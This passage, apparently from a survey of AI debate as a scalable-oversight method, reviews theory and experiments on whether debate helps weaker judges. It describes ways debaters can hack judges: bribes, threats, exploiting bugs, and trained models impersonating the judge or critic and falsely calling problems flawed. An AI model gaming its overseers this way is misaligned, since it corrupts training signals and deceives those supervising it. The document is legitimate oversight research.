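Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do much better while human judgement remains a black box that the debaters and the judge can consult but not look inside. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the number of consultations needed for a reliable verdict grows with ρᵈ. This holds even if the checker sees the whole tree of claims and has help from an honest Bob.

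A checker who makes *m* consultations can't cover every place where a lie could be. For any plan of checking, some set of false answers would reverse the conclusion while leaving the checker at most an *m*/ρᵈ chance of consulting any of them. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), the checker needs at least 52 consultations to be right 90% of the time.

These consultations include Bob's predictions of what a person would say, so the result limits the total work of checking, not only the judge's time. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge needs only one consultation, but Bob may have to go through the whole argument to choose it.

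A method could avoid the limit by using more information than the answers to individual questions. Shamir's method for checking PSPACE problems with one prover does this by using an exact description of the computation. For human judgement, that would require something like the source code of a person's opinions, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They suggest that Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice might help in some other way, but leave this open.

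Under the debate rules, Bob, the second debater, has to understand how the parts of an argument support the whole, but he doesn't have to know which parts are false. A calculator and a source of random numbers could do much of his job. *How to Avoid Debate* reaches a similar conclusion using one AI system and no opponent. The system presents its work, and spot checks are enough to verify it if the final answer stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. The stability that lets debate handle obfuscated arguments therefore also removes much of the need for a second debater.

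### Are real arguments stable enough?

In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small wherever people combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and in court. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority remains even if a sixth of all the studies have serious flaws. The researchers argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough judgements.

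An argument can be stable even if it rests on little evidence. If everything depends on one decisive study, ρ is 1 and Bob checks that study. Problems arise when an argument has many separate places where a single error would overturn the conclusion, as in a close vote or a mathematical proof. If a proof has 99 steps that must all hold, ρ is 99.

Contracts and laws can also be this fragile. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate uses them as its main example of work that needs supervision, and mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained great power by writing a few key phrases into state laws. The legislators who passed those laws did not realise how much power they were giving him. A contract is short enough for Bob to read in full, so doubly-efficient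 debate could still apply. None of the three methods can handle an argument that is both fragile and too long to write out.

*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making arguments more robust through repetition, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This reduces the harm from random mistakes but helps much less against a liar if the argument depends on every step. If three people judge each of 99 steps, Alice can pass off one false step by misreporting only two of the 297 answers. Checking one answer at random would catch her 0.7% of the time, compared with 1% if each step had only one answer. To withstand a liar, an argument needs several routes to the same conclusion.

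Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of their mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This would work well if a computer could check every fragile argument, which they describe as an optimistic hope. Whether people can find stable arguments in messy, informal debates is still an open question.

Barnes and Christiano were more pessimistic in 2020. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough to verify. In their physics puzzles, even simple, well-established answers required long honest arguments that depended on nearly every step. Under the newer rules, an honest debater with only such an argument would lose. The supervisor would not be fooled, but could not tell from the verdict whether the answer was false or just hard to defend.

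## Does debate help when only the debaters can see the evidence?

An honest debater with a long, fragile argument may lose, but a single line of text can settle some disputes. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tested debate on such disputes. The debaters had read a short story, and the judge had seen little or none of it.

The questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Most of its stories are science fiction, around 5,000 words long, and old and obscure enough that few judges would know them. The later experiments used only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but readers with unlimited time got right. Each question had four possible answers, and the experimenters kept the correct one and a tempting wrong one.

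### Why a quotation is a cheap check

A judge who can't see the story can't search it for evidence, but can read the lines that debaters quote from it. A computer compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified if the words match exactly. This check catches nearly every invented quotation (in the earlier model, a hit rate close to 1) and almost never flags a genuine one (a false-alarm rate close to 0).

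Finding the relevant line takes the most effort. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the stories averaged 27,700 characters and a debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, or about 1/111 of an average story. A judge who picked a passage of that length at random would rarely find the relevant one, much like the judge who could check only one of 99 steps.

The computer checks only that the quoted words appear in the story. One question in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer adds that the masters are bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers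 arrive damaged. The dishonest writer argued that bounty hunters would want their captives undamaged. The reply quoted another line, in which the ship says, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

In the reply, the debater also pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, because it is a claim about the whole text. But if it were false, the opponent could refute it by quoting one line.

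### Judges who could see the story

In the first of these experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the full story. Fourteen hired writers each argued for assigned answers in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations that judges could click to see in context. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, five times as large if the answer was wrong.

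About half of the questions had a wrong answer that passed both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. Judges answered 68.0% of these correctly with only the story, 73.3% when they also had the quotations, and 71.7% when they had the quotations and the arguments. On the remaining questions, quotations also improved accuracy, but adding arguments didn't improve it further.

The researchers suggested several reasons. The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody pointed out the flaws in them. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them. The short time limit also made the task artificial, although pilot tests with limits between 60 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy.

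The two-turn experiment tested the first of these explanations by adding rebuttals. It also used 16 judges selected for their performance and gave them five minutes for each judgement. Judges were right 72.2% of the time when they saw the arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% when they saw only the story and quotations, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, about 13% of answers were wrong with or without the arguments. Poor writing probably doesn't explain why the arguments failed to help, because those the researchers reviewed averaged more than 7 out of 10 for quality.

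Both experiments gave the comparison group the story and the best quotations, so they tested what arguments add to evidence a judge can already see. In 2026, Carro and colleagues contrasted these results with the gains found when researchers hid the story from the judge.

### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely in 2023. They recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. If *p* is the final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue,

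judge's score = log₂ p − 0.05t

This is a logarithmic score with a second term that discourages the judge from continuing until the debaters have revealed most of the story.

The 84% accuracy for debate comes from 154 debates, and the 74% for consultancy comes from 96 sessions with a single human consultant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds to consultancy's 4.0. They revealed 3.5% of the story, or about 970 characters, while consultancies revealed 5.8%, or about 1,600. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges needed fewer quotations in debates because they could believe a claim that the opponent failed to refute. The same thing happened in the cat-and-dog game, where players rarely had to reveal a pixel.

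The comparison was not a clean randomised experiment. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy condition until June, and the participants changed in the meantime.

The researchers then examined why each wrong verdict happened. Each condition had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so the percentages are rough, and one verdict could have several causes. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a third, the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of the wrong verdicts.

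Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to miss less evidence and better consultants to hide more of it. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too, so this expectation needs testing.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were wrong in 13% of consultancies when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 40% when a human did. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, judges were wrong in 26% of consultancies.

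### Language models as debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) produced better debates with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model, which had not seen the story, chose the most persuasive one. The 21 human judges, who had passed a trial phase, answered 47 questions.

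| Debaters or consultant | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate raised both the human and AI judges' accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with having no help. An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between the AI judge's accuracy with no help and its accuracy with the story.

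The study also tested whether more persuasive debaters lead judges towards or away from the truth. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters and gave each an Elo rating, a chess measure of skill, based on how often it won. Calculating the rating doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer, and judges were more accurate after debates between two copies of a highly rated debater. One likely reason is that better debaters quoted more of the story accurately, while weaker ones invented more quotations.

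In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. But the AI judge was also too trusting. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that it had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. When half of the consultants defend wrong answers, a judge that believes 90% of them cannot score above 60%, because even if it accepts every right answer, it also accepts 80% of the wrong ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes consultancy as a setting that can induce automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's advice.

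Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison later in 2024 with different models and two more kinds of question based on a hidden text. Debate again beat consultancy, but making the debaters stronger improved accuracy less than it had in Khan and colleagues' study. Neither group trained its debaters to win, and such training puts much more pressure on the judge than choosing the best of a few arguments does.

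### Finding the evidence or reasoning about it

Debaters can help a judge by finding the right line in the text or by explaining what it means. Khan and colleagues tested these separately by letting debaters use only quotations, only arguments, or both. Their AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Arguments gave the dishonest debater a chance to mislead the judge, so adding them to the quotations lowered accuracy. Human judges may be similar, since 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

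The exchange of arguments does not seem to be what matters most, since longer debates did not help. In Khan and colleagues' tests, extra rounds did not make the strongest AI judge more accurate and made weaker ones less accurate. Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one without a significant change in accuracy.

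Another test removes only the rebuttals. In double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, but neither advocate responds to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared this with debate and with ordinary consultancy on QuALITY:

| Questions | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
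| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, hearing both sides accounts for 8.7 of the 9 points by which debate beat a single consultant. On hard questions, it accounts for 5.3 of the 9, so rebuttals may help more there.

Khan and colleagues' analysis of mistakes by human judges also suggests that the honest debater's failure to find the right evidence did more harm than the judges' errors in checking it. In the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations 67% of the time and had not responded adequately to its opponent 26% of the time. An opponent is useful here largely because it has a reason to reveal the lines that a dishonest consultant would leave out.

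A judge who can read the text doesn't need debaters to pick quotes from it. Every AI judge that Kenton and colleagues tested, including the weakest, was more accurate after reading the article than after a debate about it. So debate is a substitute for reading, and a supervisor who has time to read the source should read it. Debate would be more useful for questions that draw on thousands of documents, but debating a 5,000-word story doesn't test whether debaters can find the right evidence in a collection that large.

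### The consultant who has to lie

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a win for debate over consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing just the wrong one, because half of all consultants have to defend a wrong answer. They also don't consider a judge with no help a fair baseline when the story is hidden, because that judge has less information than one who hears a debate.

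*Open consultancy* (Fabien Roger, 2024) proposed letting an expert choose which answer to defend and training it to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is easier to defend, this training rewards even a deceptive expert for choosing it. Roger argued that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate. Suppose the correct answer is usually easier to defend, but judges react unpredictably to individual arguments. In a single debate, the wrong side may win by luck. An expert that can't predict the judge's reactions does best by choosing the correct answer, because it wins more often.

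Julian Michael replied in the comments that the even split was meant to measure how much a judge learns from each method. With an expert that is usually right, a judge could score well by always agreeing. Michael thought the fair comparison for open consultancy was a form of debate in which the model also chooses its answer. Akbir Khan objected that a true argument may not be more convincing than a false one when the judge hears it alone. Someone could write a plausible case that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept either, but in a debate the judge has to compare them.

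Kenton and colleagues tested both open formats by selecting the sessions in which the model had been assigned the answer it would have chosen. When the text was hidden from judges, they were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. But they were about as likely to believe the consultant when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. With open debate, judges rejected the model's wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more of its right ones. This could make debate the better source of training rewards even where judges are less accurate overall.

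Sudhir and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't depend on how often the expert lies. They compare *p*₁, the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing an expert defend it, with *p*₀, the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing an expert defend that:

advantage of honesty = log p₁ − log p₀

This serves the same purpose as *s* − *f* in the earlier model. In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, the experts had a calculator and the judge did not. Honesty had the largest advantage under debate, a smaller one when the judge worked alone, and a smaller one still under consultancy.

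### When the judge lacks skill

In the hidden-story experiments, the judges could usually have answered the question themselves if they had been able to read the text. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak models differed only in what they could see. They chose this setting after finding that debate did not help models of the GPT-4 generation when the judge had the same information as the debaters. They expect debate to fail in this setting without verified quotations, because a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is true.

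A quotation can give the judge a missing fact but not the ability to reason about it, and some of what an expert knows can't be quoted at all. In the iceberg puzzle, a genuine textbook sentence about displacement would not have shown the judge which of the two meanings of "the iceberg" the dishonest debater was using.

A judge that can't see the text still needs some skill to benefit from a debate. Khan and colleagues found that some AI judges believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. Google's Gemma 7B, the weakest judge that Kenton and colleagues tested, could see the same kind of verified quotations as the other judges, but it was no more accurate after a debate than when it answered without the article or any help.

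## Does debate help when the judge sees everything but is less able?

A person supervising a stronger AI system can often see the whole problem but lacks the skill or background knowledge to judge the answer. Researchers have tested debate in this setting with exam questions, computer programs, visual puzzles and little-known scientific facts. The results are more mixed than in experiments where the judge can't see the story being debated.

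### Exam questions in 2024

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2024. Alongside questions about texts hidden from the judge, they used five sets of text questions where the judge and debaters had the same information. These covered general exam subjects, graduate-level science, school mathematics, formal logic and common misconceptions. A sixth set combined college-level questions with images. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and the judge was one of four models.

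Debate beat consultancy, a weak baseline, but on the text questions only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5, was more accurate with debate than when judging alone (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. The GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence, since correcting for the four comparisons would push its p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05.

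The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were on logic questions, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often named the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use it. The other 12 were on common misconceptions, and in half of them the question was ambiguous, so the dishonest debater could choose a reading that suited its answer.

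Asking judges to reason step by step before their verdict either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. The researchers suspected that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. They also pointed out that developers mostly train models to answer questions, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them.

### A critic who is free to agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested newer models in debates between a proposer, which writes an answer, and a critic, which may agree with that answer. Both are copies of the same model and argue for two rounds before a weaker judge gives its verdict. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic.

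The researchers used 976 competition programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle shows several coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Both kinds of task have known answers, so they could check the judge's verdicts.

The table compares three macro-F1 scores, each the average of the judge's scores on approvals and rejections. The lone judge sees the problem and the answer but no arguments. The scores for critics and lone judges are approximate, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong verdicts.

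| Debater and judge | Task | Critic | Lone judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 0.86 | 0.66 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.90 | 0.74 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.74 | 0.62 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
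| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 0.74 | 0.73 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the last two. The three gains remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though their intervals are wide, especially for the puzzles. In the last two pairings, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than 3 to 5 points.

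### A critic who judges better than the judge

All the debating models were better at checking answers than at finding them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems and correctly judged 76% to 91% of answers. Since this was true even in the two pairings where debate didn't help, it can't explain why debate helped in the other three.

The gap between critic and judge matches the results better. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge working alone at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was either no better or worse, so the judge had little to learn from it.

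Elasky and colleagues also changed the size of this gap directly. In the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B, they replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with another copy of the larger model. The judge's score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its score with debate stayed at about 0.84, so the gain from debate fell from 14 points to 3. The stronger judge could already find most of the errors that the critic would have pointed out.

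### A judge who tests the objection

The second condition is that the judge must check what the critic says. One programming problem asks for a tree, a network that branches out from a single root, with *n* nodes and a given total *s*. Each node's count is one for itself plus one for every node below it, and *s* is the sum of these counts. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*, when it should have rejected all totals below 2*n* − 1.

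Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, traced the sample inputs from the problem statement and one easy case, then approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed to the minimum of 2*n* − 1. The judge derived this minimum itself and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), a plain-language account of the experiments, uses this case to illustrate how a critic can turn a hard overall judgement into a small claim that the judge can test.

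The researchers had Claude Opus review a sample of transcripts to measure how often judges did such checking. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a debate. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, this share was 82% in consultancy but only 31% in debate. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were testimony. No person checked Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but ordinary labelling errors would not easily explain a drop as large as gpt-oss-20B's.

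Telling judges to be more suspicious doesn't reliably fix this. The judge's original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the program independently. In one case, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but Qwen3.5-35B rejected it on the grounds that it would write to position −1 of a list, which the line just before ruled out. Removing the instructions about suspicion raised this judge's consultancy score by 8 points and reduced its gain from debate from 14 points to 7, but it made gpt-oss-20B worse.

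### Which mistakes the critic prevents

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. Wrong acceptances fell by between 7 and 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while wrong rejections changed by less than 3 points. Only about a quarter of the programs from Qwen3.5-122B were wrong, so a 7-point fall meant that the judge accepted roughly 33% of those wrong programs after debate, compared with 61% after consultancy. Wrong acceptances are the mistakes that do the most harm in training.

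The kind of improvement also depends on how the judge performs without debate. Judging answers without any debate, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about a third of the right ones, perhaps because it could solve only 29% of the puzzles itself. Adding the critic's first message raised its acceptance of right answers by 33 percentage points and of wrong ones by 8.5. Adding only the proposer's defence also led it to accept more right answers, but it accepted many more wrong ones too.

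Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. Leaving those speeches out also cut the cost of checking one program from about 5.9 cents to 2.1 cents for the larger Qwen models. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain on programs, because adding a second consultant who wrote and defended its own answer did not reliably help.

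### How far these results reach

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge and the judge also checked less, so the experiment can't show whether either problem alone would have prevented a gain. A critic no better than the judge could in principle still help if the two made different mistakes. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models, and two of those pairings used puzzles, so the models' general ability or the type of task might account for part of the difference.

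It is also unclear how much the judge contributed. When debate helped, judges scored within 3 points of the critic, so a supervisor could have got labels of about the same quality by copying the critic's verdict. Copying is safe only if the critic is trying to be accurate. The programming prompts described the exercise as a collaborative review that both models could win, and they instructed the critic to agree with reasonable solutions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a critic that tries to mislead the judge.

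Elasky and colleagues recommend testing debate before using it on a new task, by comparing the critic and judge on a small set of problems with known answers and then reading transcripts to see whether the judge checks objections. This is practical for programs but hard for research plans and other work where reliable answers are scarce.

An answer key can also be wrong. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, judges appeared to approve 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. The instructions for one task called for a series of dates including both the first and last day, but its test required one day fewer. An automated review found problems in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

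Mathematics poses a different difficulty, because a critic can expose a bad step in a solution without showing that the answer is wrong. Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer to olympiad problems through nonsensical steps, even on problems released too recently for the models to have memorised. The researchers therefore plan to test debate with grading schemes that award marks for individual steps.

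### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues reported results with human judges in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The judges were online participants without specialist knowledge, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up.

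Before reading the debate, participants gave their view on a broader question, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half held the false view. They then chose between two more specific statements. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that a US ban in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for passenger flights, and the false one was that the government had supported research but concluded that such flights were not viable. The honest debater mentioned Concorde, a supersonic jet that entered passenger service in 1976. A judge who remembered Concorde could immediately tell which statement was true. On less familiar topics, a judge might have to rely only on how plausible the two arguments seemed.

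The study had 507 participants across five experiments. The table covers the 92 who judged an ordinary debate and the 80 who questioned a single consultant defending either the true or the false statement.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
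| Right at the end | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 58 before, 68 after | 57 before, 73 after |

Debate corrected many more people than it misled. In consultancy, people who started right and people who started wrong were about equally likely to switch, so the switches largely cancelled out. Consultancy still made people more confident than debate did.

The rise in accuracy after debate is statistically significant (p = .028 after correction), but it isn't clear that the judges ended up better than chance. With 92 judges, an accuracy of 57.6% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. If the true accuracy were 57.6%, a study would need about 340 judges to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%.

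The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by 9 points, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size. The changes in accuracy favour debate more. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points with debate and fell by 2.5 with consultancy, a difference of about 19 points with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 36. This is some evidence that debate is better, but its advantage could be anywhere from slight to very large.

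Accuracy rose most among judges who began with the false general view, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Among those who began with the true view, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, and the first group had more room to improve.

Accuracy rose further when the researchers grouped participants who had read the same debate into threes and took the majority answer. These 72 groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when more confident participants had more influence. In a separate experiment, discussing the question after the debate made participants more confident but no more accurate.

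### Why AI judges responded differently

AI judges saw the same debates but did not consistently improve. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate and GPT-5.2 more accurate, although both started at about 85%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, but not significantly, while GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed. Three small open models became less accurate, but only Gemma-3-4B's fall, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant.

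Part of the small models' decline came from a preference for whichever argument they read first. Llama-3.1-8B chose the true statement 83% of the time when the argument for it came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. Averaging over both orders stops this bias from favouring either side, but the judge still loses much of the information in the debate.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger AI judges had less to gain because their training data probably included most of the facts. The human judges lacked this knowledge, so a debate could supply it. In this way, the human experiment resembles those with hidden stories, even though the researchers hid no document. But prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for why Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 had opposite results.

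To give the AI judges starting beliefs similar to the people's, the researchers instructed them to hold either the true or the false general view. This brought the five larger models' average starting accuracy close to 50%. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of two of them, GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%). When the models were instructed to hold the false view, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

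An instruction to hold a view isn't the same as believing it, though. The prompt also included an instruction to change that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The results may partly reflect how each model handled these competing instructions, a problem the human judges didn't have.

The difference in ability between judge and debater may matter too. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters in ability to learn much, and that the small models were too weak to assess the arguments. But human judges presumably knew even less about these topics than the small models did, and they improved, so a judge's ability to weigh an argument may matter separately from how much it already knows. Carro and colleagues didn't measure how well the debaters could tell true statements from false ones, so their study can't test whether the critic-judge gap that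 Elasky and colleagues found also explains these results.

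## Does the judge's accuracy survive when debaters are trained to win?

Most of the debaters in these experiments were not trained to win, and training would change how they argue. Each win in training makes the model more likely to argue the same way again, whether or not it won by being right. If the judge trusts confident writing, the model learns to write confidently. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

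An early theoretical paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), lists several ways a debater might try to win without having the better answer. It might find a bug in the software that runs the debate, or the equivalent of a bug in a human judge. It might bribe or threaten the judge, which requires only that the judge believe the debater could follow through. A losing debater might also complicate the dispute to make the outcome more random, as players do in Go.

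### How training can defeat a good judge

A judge can be fairly accurate at the start of training and nearly useless by the end without changing at all. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and the judge approves 80% of those. Another 25% are wrong in ordinary ways, and the judge approves 20% of them. The last 5% are wrong but in a style that the judge always approves. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its approval rate. After *t* rounds, the three kinds are in the ratio

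0.7 × 0.8ᵗ : 0.25 × 0.2ᵗ : 0.05

| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers the judge approves | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 66% | 76% |
| 2 | 88% | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 60% | 88% | 48% |
| 20 | 14% | 97% | 11% |

Training works at first, because it removes the model's ordinary mistakes. Then the model gradually adopts the style that always wins approval. Its reward, shown by the approval rate, rises throughout.

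A critic could prevent this without making the judge perfect. If the critic's objections cut the judge's approval of the third kind of answer from 100% to 70%, and the judge still approved 80% of right answers, right answers would eventually replace the rest.

### The first gain from training

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reported the first success in making a judge more accurate by training debaters to win. They trained a model to debate against itself about stories the judge couldn't see, and the judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the judge did not produce this gain. A 2023 attempt to train debaters had not significantly improved accuracy. Michael explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the team also trained a better-calibrated judge, because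 the AI judge from earlier experiments was too easy to exploit.

These debaters defended assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026 by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. They used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge and did not train it. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

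In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate version, Bob wrote a critique of her solution before the judge decided. The same model played Alice and Bob under different instructions and learned from both roles. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the true answer, to show roughly how well training could work with a perfect judge. The other two versions used the true answers only to measure the results.

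| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a judge:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is modest. The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less, and Alice's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

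Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of her solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared that problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, Alice didn't develop the same habits, although she still took shortcuts. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex, but this rarely won him most of the judge's votes. In one version, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, because his reward was higher when the judge rejected Alice's answer.

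When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned during training to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers describe this as a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently from one that had only been told to.

Two remedies that did not use a critic failed. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster hacking, and making Alice number her steps lowered her peak accuracy.

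### The word limit and the extra round

The results depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. In early runs without a limit, they grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer critiques. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised him for exceeding them. This kept the game balanced, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

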